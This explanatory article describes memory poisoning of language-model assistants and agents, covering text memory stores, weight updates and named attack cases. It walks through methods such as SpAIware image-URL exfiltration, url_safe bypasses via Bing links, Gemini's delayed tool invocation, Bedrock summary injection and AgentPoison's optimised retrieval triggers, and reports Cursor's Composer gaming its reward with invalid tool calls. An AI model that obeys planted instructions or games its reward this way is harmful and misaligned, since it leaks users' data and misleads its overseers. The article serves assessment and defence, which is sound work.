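# Planted memories in language-model assistants, and what they predict for models that learn in their weights

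## How an assistant remembers, in text and in weights

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, read files, search the web and, as agents, carry out tasks with software tools. Many now keep information from one conversation to the next, which spares users from repeating themselves but also makes lasting manipulation possible. A web page, a file or another user's queries can plant false information in an assistant's memory, and the assistant may act on it weeks later. Many papers call this memory poisoning. The term used here is memory injection, which means getting content chosen by an attacker into an assistant's stored text so that it affects later conversations. The documented cases involve text, but a newer and much smaller body of research examines what happens when the model's weights change as people use it.

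### Context, store and weights

A language model works from a *context*, the text it receives at each step. Software splits this text into short pieces called tokens. The context contains the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any results from the assistant's tools. A *session* is one conversation or task, and the application clears the context when the session ends.

Everything else the model knows is stored in its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine its behaviour. Developers usually adjust these before release and then freeze them. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, a user's praise in a chat therefore doesn't change the model. When Claude seems to remember someone, it is drawing on chat information stored in a separate database.

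A *memory store* is a database of text kept outside the model between sessions. Content enters it through a *write channel*, such as a tool call that saves a note or a process that automatically summarizes the conversation. During *retrieval*, the system picks items from the store and places them in the context for a new task.

The *adapter* is a third option between the frozen model and the text store. It is a small set of extra weights that developers train on top of a fixed model, often by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares it to a sticky note on a cookbook page and puts its size at about that of a short phone video. That is small enough that a service could keep one for each customer, or even make one for each conversation and delete it afterward.

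### Why a model confuses data with instructions

The developer's rules, the user's request, a fetched web page and a retrieved note all reach the model as tokens in a single sequence. Developers put markers around the parts and train the model to give a user's words more authority than a web page's. This works much of the time, but it is a trained tendency that nothing inside the model enforces. A database program can keep a command separate from the values it operates on, so that a customer's surname never runs as a command, but a language model has no such separation. A flat ban on following instructions in documents wouldn't help either, because people often want the model to do that, as when they ask it to "follow the set-up steps in this file".

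In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in content the model will read, and the model treats them as if its user had given them. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks through agent memory, describes an email that misstates a user's preference so that outgoing invoices also go to a stranger. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the false preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left the context.

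The stages are easier to follow in a milder, invented case. Maria runs a small office and has an assistant that buys supplies. She asks it to compare prices for printer paper, and it opens a page from the supplier Aldermoor Paper. The page is worded as if the customer already prefers Aldermoor, though Maria has expressed no preference. At the end of the session, the assistant's store nevertheless contains a note that the user prefers Aldermoor. A month later, she asks for envelopes, the note comes back into the context, and the assistant orders from Aldermoor without checking other suppliers.

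By then the note no longer depends on the page. It appears beside Maria's request as a plain fact about her. Unless the store also kept the note's *provenance*, a record of where the content came from and who was responsible for it, nothing in the context distinguishes the note from a preference she actually expressed.

### The two update rules

Yang and colleagues write the text version in a deliberately general form:

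$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory store after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ is everything that happened in that session: the request, the agent's actions, what its tools returned and the final answer. $U$ is whatever the system does when it writes to the store, such as extracting facts or merging them with old ones. The second formula describes retrieval, which takes the new request $x_t$ and the store as the previous session left it, and returns $c_t$, the text that goes into the context along with the request. Aldermoor's page enters through $\tau_t$, since $\tau_t$ includes tool results.

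$U$ differs a good deal between systems. Of the five open-source systems in *MemoryDojo*, A-MEM keeps linked notes, Graphiti a graph of entities and relations, Letta a hierarchy of memories, Mem0 extracted facts, and Memora linked records of facts and episodes. The same planted sentence may survive word for word in one store, as a paraphrase in another and as a fragment in a third.

For weights, the clearest formulation comes from Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, who study chat services that practise *test-time training*, meaning that they update weights during use on the inputs they receive. Written as a sum, their rule is:

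$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} + \Delta\phi_t, \qquad \Delta\phi_t \text{ computed from } q_t \text{ and } \phi_{t-1}$$

The adapter after turn $t$ is $\phi_t$, which starts at zero, and the user's query is $q_t$. Here $t$ counts turns within a conversation, while in the text rule it counts sessions. At each turn the service answers with the old adapter, then takes one training step that makes the words of the query more predictable to the model, with more emphasis on queries the model predicted badly. The base model stays fixed, and the service never trains on the model's own answers.

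Both rules make a new state from the old state and some input, but the second has no selection step like $\rho$. The adapter helps compute every token of every later answer, whether or not the subject is paper. Maria's text note has no effect in a session where retrieval leaves it out, and an operator can find it in the store and delete it. An adapter, by contrast, is an array of numbers in which the effects of successive queries add up, and training computed each step from weights that earlier steps had already changed.

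What a model gains from a single piece of text also matters. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote twenty invented facts one after another into Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One fact was that a made-up metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a fresh adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next. In one condition the training data repeated the fact in two fixed formats, and in another it restated the fact in 24 varied examples.

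After repetition, the model could often state the fact but often failed to use it. It scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading, which accepts a relevant statement of the fact, than under strict grading, which requires the right conclusion. Varied examples cut that gap to 3 or 4 points. After all twenty writes, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts with repetition and 46% with varied examples. The unmodified model scored 91% under lenient grading with the fact in its prompt and 4% without it.

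So text in the context works at once, while a weight update of this kind is unreliable and later updates weaken it. If a supplier's claim got into the weights through bare repetition, the assistant would be more likely to learn to recite Maria's supposed preference than to act on it when ordering envelopes. This is an extrapolation from experiments with invented facts on small models, and it doesn't mean that weight updates are harmless. An update may disturb a general tendency, such as the readiness to refuse harmful requests, which Feng and colleagues test, without involving any stored fact. Forgetting was also incomplete. In 54 cases where the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, a median of 69% of the original rise in that fact's likelihood remained.

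### How long each kind of state lasts, and whom it reaches

Someone judging an assistant needs to know which of these states it has, because lifetime and reach set the limits of the damage.

| Lasting state | Lifetime | Reach | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes loaded into every session | Until someone edits or deletes them | All later sessions of the user or team | In products |
| Records retrieved when relevant | The same, but they act only when retrieved | One user, or everyone who shares the store | In products |
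| Adapter reset after each answer | One answer | The person asking | Research |
| Adapter kept for a session | Until the session ends | That session | Research |
| Adapter kept per user or customer | Until retraining or rollback | Everyone it serves | Early commercial use, per customer |
| Model shared by all users | Until the developer replaces it | All users | In a few products |

ChatGPT has both kinds of text memory. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes saved memories as details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, and recommends them for anything it should always keep in mind. A second setting lets ChatGPT draw on past chats when they seem useful, without retaining every detail. In June 2026, OpenAI said that the older saved memories depended on strong cues during a conversation, such as a direct request to remember a trip. It contrasted them with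 "dreaming", a method introduced in April 2025 in which ChatGPT curates memories in the background from the chat history. With dreaming, ChatGPT can save a memory at a moment when the user could not notice it.

According to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, the memory system that OpenAI began rolling out on 4 June 2026 can now also use files from a personal library and content from connected apps, depending on the account. Text that the user did not write might enter through either source.

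As far as published work shows, the short-lived adapters exist only in laboratories. Feng and colleagues cite experiments by Antonelli and colleagues (2026) in which the weights return to their starting values after each answer. Feng and colleagues also built their own service on four open-weight models, in which an adapter lasts for one session. In such a service, Maria's false preference would vanish when she closed the conversation.

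In Google's Titans design, which belongs to the same family, a small memory module updates its own weights whenever it receives surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that retrains an agent on its own past attempts during deployment, behind an ordinary chat interface. On the paper's test task, weight updates carried over to new scenarios better than learning from context did, and with less forgetting. This result is more favourable than that of O'Neill and colleagues, though it concerns a different kind of learning. Nothing in the interface would show users that the model had changed.

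Customer-specific adapters have reached the market in two forms. Google's Vertex AI platform lets businesses train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, as Transformer notes, and the business decides when to train and on what. In the second form, retraining is automatic. *Powering Inference for the Continual Learning Era* is a vendor's account of Baseten's work with a company called Trajectory, which retrains models on records of how customers (here, client companies) used them. A finished adapter goes live in roughly an hour, and the routing software compares the new version with the old on real traffic before promoting it. Baseten describes a single product serving hundreds of distinct models across its users as a future stage.

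### What developers train on

The best-documented case of a shared model that learns from live use is Cursor, a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) describe training the model on accepted and rejected suggestions through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion receives a reward of 0.75, a rejected one receives −0.25 and showing nothing receives 0, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Releasing a version and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called the approach unusual, since most other providers trained on static datasets or paid labellers and released a named model every few months.

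Cursor has since extended the method to Composer, its coding agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor could ship a new version as often as every five hours, after running it through the company's test suites. All the learning goes into one shared model, though Cursor was exploring versions for particular organisations.

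The rule that Feng and colleagues study trains the model on the input itself, whereas Cursor's method rewards what the model did and treats what it read only as context. If Maria's assistant learned the way Composer does, Aldermoor's page could change the weights only if it first changed an order and the buyers' reactions then rewarded that order. This attack is less direct, but it would change a model that serves everyone.

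Reward-based training can also go wrong without an attacker. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because they brought no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

Most developers have been slower to let a released model change. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives the practical reason that benchmark reports, red-team reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights, and no longer apply once those weights change. Gabe Goodhart, an architect at IBM, raises the related issue of trust, since users expect what worked yesterday to work today. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that teams must first settle how to handle poisoning and rollback, and observes that learning through stored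 text is already coming into use because it is cheap, inspectable and reversible.

It is also difficult to decide what an assistant should learn from a remark. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single user turn may support several changes that apply under different conditions, or none. For example, "Order from Aldermoor this time" should not become a standing rule.

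Public statements about *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning after release without losing earlier knowledge, have promised more than these deployments deliver. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that it might be less difficult than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In November 2025, Google published a research framework called Nested Learning, with a prototype, Hope, whose parts update at different speeds. Goodhart thought its results did not resolve the problem of forgetting. Cursor and Baseten describe frequent retraining, with tests before or during each release, which is narrower than what was forecast.

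Text memories can already become training data in ChatGPT. If a user leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may use their chats and saved memories to improve its models, though it excludes business and education accounts by default. Turning off memory does not change this setting, or vice versa, according to Exame's *Como ver o que o ChatGPT lembra sobre você* (2026). A false note like Maria's could therefore be used to train a later model. OpenAI does not say how it selects or filters training material, and one note among the records of about 1.2 billion weekly users would probably have very little effect on that model, but the note would still be in Maria's own account the next time she placed an order.

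## Tracing how a web page or file becomes a saved chatbot memory

Maria's false preference came to affect her envelope order in five steps, which the table below describes in general terms. Since 2024, security researchers have traced the same steps in ChatGPT, Gemini and other products, often with more alarming results. Someone assessing an assistant can go through the steps in order and collect evidence at each one. It also matters which step a vendor's fix blocks, since a fix tends to block only one.

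| Step | What the assessor looks for | What a defence at this step achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Pages, files, images and emails that can reach the context | Hostile text never reaches the model |
| Writing | A memory tool call, an automatic summary or another write channel | Outside content cannot create a note (closing the entry) |
| Storing | The note's exact wording in the settings page or database | Someone can find the note and delete it |
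| Loading | The note's presence in the context of a new session | A stored note has no effect |
| Effect | A changed answer, a changed action, or data sent to an outside server | Data cannot leave (closing the exit), though answers can still change |

The last two steps need a fresh session, because in the original one the hostile page is still in the context and could cause any odd behaviour without the saved memory.

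### False facts about the user

The earliest of these cases dates from May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger first worked out how the feature operated. He got ChatGPT to reveal its standing instructions, which showed that a tool named "bio" saves notes and that a section at the end of the instructions carries them into each new conversation. When the tool runs, "Memory updated" appears above the reply, and the user can click it to see what changed.

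Rehberger then tried three ways of bringing a stranger's text into a chat. The first was a Google document, which ChatGPT could open through a new feature for connected apps. The document contained false statements about the user and instructions to remember them. ChatGPT saved each statement as a separate memory and used them in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. He could create dozens of false memories at once, and a similar instruction deleted all existing memories.

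The third way, web browsing, failed at first. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's page but did not call the memory tool. He suspected that a fixed rule in the software disabled tools once outside content had entered the chat, which would have prevented web pages from planting memories. Further tests ruled this out. When the page asked for both an image and a memory, ChatGPT sometimes produced both, at least two or three times that he saw. Delaying the tool call to a later turn also worked occasionally. He concluded that the protection probably relied on a language model's judgement, perhaps a second model call that looked for instructions.

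OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", which meant that it considered the behaviour a fault in the model rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because anyone who can add to or delete from a user's profile can affect every later conversation. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as damage, since this demonstration filled the user's profile with falsehoods but did not send any data out of ChatGPT.

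### SpAIware and what its fix closed

A month later Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that was harder to classify that way. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how he combined a planted memory with an older method of stealing data. To display an image from the web, the ChatGPT app requests it from the server at the image's address. If the model writes part of the conversation into that address, the request sends that text to whoever runs the server.

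Rehberger had reported the image route in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe, which determines whether the app may display a given address. But the check ran in the app on the user's device, and at first only the web version had it. The iOS app remained vulnerable, as were the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI released in 2024.

Memory made that gap much more serious. In the demonstration, a user of the macOS app asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website. Text on the site makes ChatGPT save a memory containing an instruction, which every new conversation then loads. The instruction makes ChatGPT add an image, which can be invisible, to its replies. The image's address carries the user's messages and ChatGPT's answers to the attacker.

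Rehberger's planted text stopped working in July 2024, but he found another version that worked. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September, in version 1.2024.247, and he presented the attack at a conference on 20 September. The fix stopped the app from sending messages to third-party servers through images (an exit, in the table's terms), but it did not stop a website or document from calling the memory tool (the entry), as Rehberger states in his post.

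One reason to start by blocking outgoing data is that software can check an address against a rule. The same check also stops leaks caused by hidden instructions that never touch memory. Keeping planted notes out of memory is harder, since the system would have to tell wanted notes from unwanted ones. Asking the user to confirm each note might help, but it has its own problems. Blocking outgoing data doesn't protect against false facts, however. Aldermoor Paper, the supplier in Maria's case, profits when her assistant places the order, so it doesn't need to receive her conversations. And a user whose ChatGPT had already saved a planted instruction would presumably still have had it after updating the app. Rehberger advised users to review their stored memories regularly.

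### Exits that opened again

Researchers at Tenable, a security company, soon found a way past the address check and reported it to OpenAI in December 2024. Tenable's advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes the method. The check always approved addresses at bing.com, and the Bing search engine gives every site in its results a bing.com link that forwards the visitor there. Any site that Bing had indexed therefore had an approved address. Tenable notes that Rehberger published similar research while the company was waiting for OpenAI's answer. The issue was still unresolved when the advisory appeared.

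Bing links are fixed, so an attacker cannot add stolen text to them. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, a fuller account from November 2025, explains how the researchers got around this by having Bing index a separate page for each letter of the alphabet. ChatGPT could then spell out a word by displaying the corresponding links in order.

According to *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026 by another security company, Radware, OpenAI later restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. Radware's researcher, Zvika Babo, got around this rule with the same idea Tenable had used, a set of ready-made addresses that each stood for one character. In his main version, ChatGPT opened them from OpenAI's own servers, so no suspicious request came from the user's device.

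These cases show the weakness of trying to close the exits through which data can leave an assistant. Each fix covered the known exit, and researchers then found a slightly different one. Passing a test of one exit therefore gives an assessor little evidence about the next, especially if the assistant can browse, send email or call other software. A planted note can also remain in memory until a new exit appears.

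### Barriers to writing, and ways around them

Vendors also try to keep untrusted content from being saved to memory. Google's Gemini generally does not use sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted content, and the memory tool appears to be one of them. In February 2025, Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* described a way around this restriction that delays the save until the user replies. A user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document makes Gemini include an instruction in the summary to save certain facts if the user replies with a common word such as "yes". The summary ends with a question that invites such a reply. When the user answers, Gemini treats the save as the user's own request.

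In Rehberger's demonstration, Gemini stored that he was 102 years old and that he believed the earth was flat, and it repeated the false age when he asked. The barrier had worked in the turn when Gemini read the document, but the summary carried the attacker's text into the next turn, when the latest message actually came from the user. A test that ends after the summary would miss this attack.

Google rated the problem low in both likelihood and impact, since the user has to upload a hostile document and then keep talking. Gemini also shows a notice when it saves a memory, and a careful reader might spot the odd sentence in the summary. Rehberger replied that it is not difficult to get a person to continue a conversation, and that the consequences for one individual could still be serious. The severity depends largely on what the assistant can do. A false age saved by a chatbot is harmless,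 but an assistant that pays invoices could send money to the wrong account if it saved a false bank detail. Google left open the possibility of a fix, but Rehberger's post doesn't mention one. Techzine reports that Google had earlier restricted the links Gemini could display. As with OpenAI's handling of SpAIware, once there was no known way left to send data out, Google took no further steps against the injection itself.

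OpenAI used a second model to separate web pages from users' memories. Tenable found that when ChatGPT opens a page, it hands the task to a model called SearchGPT, which cannot read or change the user's memories. Hostile text on the page can still mislead SearchGPT, which can then pass instructions to ChatGPT in its answer. Tenable's researchers demonstrated this by leaving a comment under a post on their own test blog and asking ChatGPT to summarize the post. SearchGPT followed the comment and ended its answer with instructions for ChatGPT, which read them as part of its own conversation and saved a memory. A flaw in how ChatGPT's website displayed code blocks let the researchers hide those instructions from the user.

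The user may not have to name a page. Tenable also built a website about an obscure subject and had it show hostile text only to SearchGPT. When Tenable then asked ChatGPT an ordinary question about the subject, ChatGPT found the site by itself.

In Tenable's demonstration, the planted memory was an instruction for ChatGPT to leak private information through the Bing links in every reply. Tenable showed this on GPT-4o. It confirmed several of its other attacks on GPT-5, then the newest model, but shows no GPT-5 version of this one. Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of the problems, and SecurityWeek also reports that OpenAI patched some of them. The flaw that let attackers write memories was apparently not among the first fixed. Tenable's advisory on that flaw, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, lists a full report to OpenAI on 30 December 2024, six requests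 for an update, and no solution. The page still read that way in November 2026, but its timeline stops in March 2025, so it is poor evidence about ChatGPT today.

By the time of Babo's work, OpenAI had added two more barriers. Once a chat had used a connector (a link to an outside account such as Gmail), it could no longer use memory. ChatGPT also would not open an attacker's web address if the address came from a memory. But a chat could still read memory first and then use a connector, so Babo planted his memories through a file that the user shares with ChatGPT. One memory was an instruction to look up a particular email from the attacker before answering anything, and to follow the instructions in it. The web addresses were in the email, so the second barrier did not block them.

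With this arrangement, the stored note only points to an email. Someone inspecting the store would see the reference but not the email's contents, and the attacker can send a new email at any time. Rehberger had demonstrated this kind of remote control at the Black Hat Europe conference. Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes a central server from which compromised copies of ChatGPT collect updated instructions. An assessor who finds a suspicious note should therefore check what it refers to.

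Babo also changed a user's stored medical history, after which ChatGPT gave misleading health advice. This attack does not need to send data out, so blocking every suspicious address would not have prevented it.

Radware gives a success rate of 100% for an improved version of its attack but does not say how many attempts it made. Bugcrowd, which receives such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack, which gives the figure some outside support. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* confirms that the attack was reported in September 2025, fixed in mid-December and made public on 8 January. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* points out that it is unknown how OpenAI fixed it. The fix may have stopped files from writing memories, stopped memories from triggering connectors, or only blocked the list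 of addresses. Only the first would have protected the medical history.

ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. The June 2026 system can use connected apps on some accounts, so the separation between connectors and memory can no longer hold exactly as Radware described it. OpenAI may have replaced that separation with something better. None of the demonstrations described here tested the new system, so the 2025 results, good or bad, may no longer apply to it.

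### When the system writes the note by itself

In the cases so far, a tool call created the memory, and ChatGPT and Gemini notify the user when that happens. *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025), by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a less visible way to create memories. It covers agents built on Amazon Bedrock, a service companies use to build their own assistants. When a session ends, a model summarizes it. Bedrock can keep the summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's standing instructions in later sessions.

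Unit 42 built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, with a separate memory for each user. A user asked it to read a page about national parks that contained invisible text. The summary covers tool results, so the summarizing model later received this text with the rest of the conversation. The text imitated the markers that Bedrock puts around a conversation, so the model treated part of the page as its own instructions and copied the attacker's rule into the summary under an invented heading.

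The assistant behaved normally throughout that session because the hidden text was aimed at the summary and had no bearing on the user's question. When the user returned a few days later to book a flight, the assistant booked it and also sent the details to the attacker by writing them into a web address and opening that address. By then the hidden text had gone from being part of a web page to being one of the developer's instructions, which rank higher.

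Amazon saw the research before publication and replied that its customers can easily prevent the attack. It pointed to Bedrock Guardrails, a filter with a setting for prompt attacks, and Unit 42 also mentions a built-in step that screens the user's input. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off, and it agrees that the case is not a vulnerability in Bedrock. It reports no test with the protections on, so Amazon's claim is plausible but untested in this research. Unit 42's employer sells a competing filter, which is a reason for some caution about its general warnings, though not about the demonstration. An assessor checking whether a particular agent is safe has to repeat the test with its operator's actual settings, then end the session and read the summary, because the attack isn't visible in the live conversation.

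### Writing to the store without persuading the model

All of these attacks work by getting a model to do something, but ordinary software flaws can also let an attacker write to a memory store. *ChatGPT Tainted Memories* (Paz, 2025) describes one that the security company LayerX found in ChatGPT. When a logged-in user clicks a malicious link, the page it opens makes the browser send ChatGPT a forged request with the user's login attached, and the request writes instructions into memory. This is called cross-site request forgery, and it has long been known from other websites. Paz withholds the technical details to keep others from copying the attack, so readers cannot check it.

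TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (November 2026) describes a more recent case involving Muse, a Meta assistant that carries out tasks in a user's online accounts. Researchers at NebuSec had Muse export a malicious web page as a document, and a flaw in the export process let them run their own code on the virtual machine that Meta reserves for each user. They could then read the conversation history and stored memories, send them to an outside server, and change what the user had told Muse to remember. They did not show access to any other user's machine. Meta fixed all the reported flaws before NebuSec published its findings, and there was no sign that anyone had exploited them.

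Training a model in how to treat untrusted text could not have prevented either attack. In LayerX's case, the model plays no part until a later session loads the note. An assessor's list of write channels therefore has to include the settings page, the API and the machine that holds the store, as well as the model's own actions.

### What companies have tried in practice

The examples above are all demonstrations that an attack was possible in a particular version of a product. There is much less evidence that anyone has used these attacks outside research, and the best of it concerns advertising.

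In February, Microsoft's security researchers reported on links to AI assistants that had appeared in email traffic over 60 days (Microsoft, 2026). Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens an assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the request also asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive requests contained whole passages of marketing copy. They all came from real businesses, including health and financial services and one security vendor. Website owners can add such buttons with freely available software.

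The button delivers its text as the user's own message. Training a model to distrust web pages therefore doesn't help, because the request reaches the assistant with the full authority of the person who clicked. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) examined this route in ChatGPT, which at the time submitted such text as soon as the page loaded. Tenable reported the problem in April 2025. OpenAI rolled out a fix to all users by the end of the month, but Tenable found on 6 May that the attack still worked. In July OpenAI said it had restricted automatic submission, using information from the browser about which site a request came from. Unlike the fix for SpAIware, this one restricted how text could reach the assistant, but it covered only one of several routes.

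Secondary reports usually describe Microsoft's findings as over 50 examples from 31 companies in 60 days, which is essentially right. The detailed part of Microsoft's post lists 50 distinct examples from 31 companies, while the introduction gives "over 50" prompts and adds that they span 14 industries. Some retellings get the numbers wrong. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports over 50 companies, confusing the number of prompts with the number of companies behind them.

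But Microsoft counted only attempts. It does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved a note, or how many recommendations changed. The only altered memory in the post is an illustration with a fictional website. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in its own Copilot. Its figures also cover only links in email it could observe, so they do not measure how common such buttons are on the web. The study does show that dozens of ordinary companies considered an assistant's memory worth manipulating, which makes Maria's supplier a realistic example, though nobody has shown that its trick works.

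Some of the missing figures can be obtained. Microsoft's post includes search queries that a company's security team can use to find such links in email and chat messages and, under some subscriptions, to identify the employees who clicked on them. A click does not prove that the assistant saved anything, so the team has to check each employee's list of memories to find out.

Criminal use appears to be rare so far. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, from November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says attackers do not yet use the technique broadly and most demonstrations come from researchers. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it fits the lack of confirmed victims in the other accounts. Kasabji adds that cases could go unnoticed because there may be no malware, stolen password or compromised account for the usual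 security tools to detect.

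## Checking whether a planted record is retrieved: AgentPoison and MINJA

ChatGPT's saved memories and Bedrock's session summaries load into every new session. Many agents instead keep hundreds or thousands of records and retrieve only a few for each task, so an assessor has to measure how likely a planted record is to be retrieved. Most of the early measurements come from two attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA. Their main experiments used models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which are now several generations old.

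### Retrieval by similarity

Both attacks target agents that learn by example. When such an agent finishes a task, it stores a record of the request and the steps it took. When a new request arrives, the software finds records of similar requests and puts them into the context, where the model imitates them. EHRAgent, for instance, answers clinicians' questions about patient records by writing database code, and seeing earlier code helps it write new code correctly.

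To measure resemblance, the software uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for the meaning of a text. A separate model, the embedder, computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A common way to compare a new request $q$ with a stored request $k$ is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,k)=\frac{E(q)\cdot E(k)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(k)\rVert}$$

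$E(q)$ and $E(k)$ are the two lists of numbers. The score is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they have little in common. The agent retrieves the records with the highest scores, up to a fixed number.

Suppose that Maria's assistant works this way and retrieves two records for each task. She asks it to order 500 white envelopes. The store holds three records, one of them planted, and the scores are invented:

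| Stored request | Stored steps | Similarity | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a pack of white envelopes (planted) | Went straight to Aldermoor Paper | 0.93 | Yes |
| Order envelopes for the newsletter | Compared three suppliers, bought the cheapest | 0.86 | Yes |
| Order two boxes of printer paper | Compared three suppliers, bought the cheapest | 0.71 | No |

Without the planted record, the assistant would have retrieved both genuine records, each of which shows it comparing suppliers. With the planted record added, the printer-paper order is still in the store but ranks third. The assistant retrieves only two records, so that order no longer enters the context.

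The formula compares only the requests, not the steps stored with them, so a record with bad steps can score as high as one with good steps. The outcome also depends on how many other records score higher and how many records the assistant retrieves. If Maria had already placed several envelope orders that scored above 0.93, the planted record would not have been retrieved. If the assistant retrieved only one record, the planted one would have been the model's only example.

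Even with the planted record in the context, the model has one example that compares suppliers and one that doesn't, and it may follow either. An assessor therefore has to measure separately whether the record is written to memory, whether it is loaded into the context, and whether it changes what the model does. Papers use "attack success rate" for more than one of these stages, which makes their headline figures hard to compare.

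### AgentPoison: an attacker who can write to the store

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can examine the embedder and add records to the store. An attacker could add records if an outside company hosts the store, or if the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. The attack adds a few records that contain a *trigger*, a short phrase chosen in advance. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent should retrieve the planted records and copy the action in them. Without the trigger, it should work normally.

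The attacker doesn't know what the later request will be about, so the trigger has to dominate the embedding of any request that contains it. Chen and colleagues wrote the search for a suitable phrase $x$ as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{x}\; L_{\text{uni}}(x)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(x)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

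Each $L$ measures how badly the phrase meets one aim, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the first two, and the $\eta$ values are limits on the others.

The first term, for uniqueness, rewards phrases that move a request's embedding far from those of genuine requests. Few genuine records lie in that part of the embedding space, so a handful of planted records is enough. Ordinary requests also stay far from the planted records, so the attack doesn't show in the agent's normal work.

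The second term, for compactness, rewards phrases that bring all triggered requests close together, whatever their subject. As a result, even a triggered request that the attacker has never seen lands beside the planted records.

The target condition requires the model to choose the attacker's action once the planted records are in its context, since retrieval alone doesn't make the attack succeed. The coherence condition requires the phrase to read like normal text, so a filter for strange wording doesn't catch it.

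Chen and colleagues removed these aims one at a time. Without uniqueness, retrieval on a question-answering agent fell from 65.5% to 25.5%, and without compactness it fell to 38.6%. Including coherence slightly lowered retrieval on two of the three agents but made the wording much more natural. Removing the target condition lowered final success on the question-answering agent, hardly changed it on a driving agent, and raised it from 58.3% to 83.6% on the medical agent.

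AgentPoison tests the full attack on three agents, each with two language models (GPT-3.5 and a version of LLaMA 3) and two kinds of embedder. The success rates below are averages over those four combinations.

| | Agent-Driver | ReAct | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Plans a car's movements | Answers questions from Wikipedia passages | Answers questions about patient records |
| Genuine records | About 23,000 | About 10,000 | About 700 |
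| Planted records | 20 (0.09%) | 4 (0.04%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| Attacker's goal | A sudden stop that throws the car off its path | A wrong or useless answer | Deletion of a patient's data |
| All retrieved records planted | 81.2% | 63.8% | 98.4% |
| Intended action, if retrieved | 80.3% | 43.1% | 54.7% |
| Final outcome | 57.5% | 68.5% | 61.6% |

Across the three agents, the attack's average success rates were 81.2% for retrieval, 59.4% for the intended action and 62.6% for the final outcome. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80% with fewer than 0.1% of records poisoned, but only the retrieval average reaches 80%, and EHRAgent's share of planted records was about three times the stated limit.

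The retrieval measure is strict, because it counts a trial as a success only if every retrieved record was planted. Chen and colleagues chose it because some agents select again from the records they retrieve, and might select a genuine record if even one were present.

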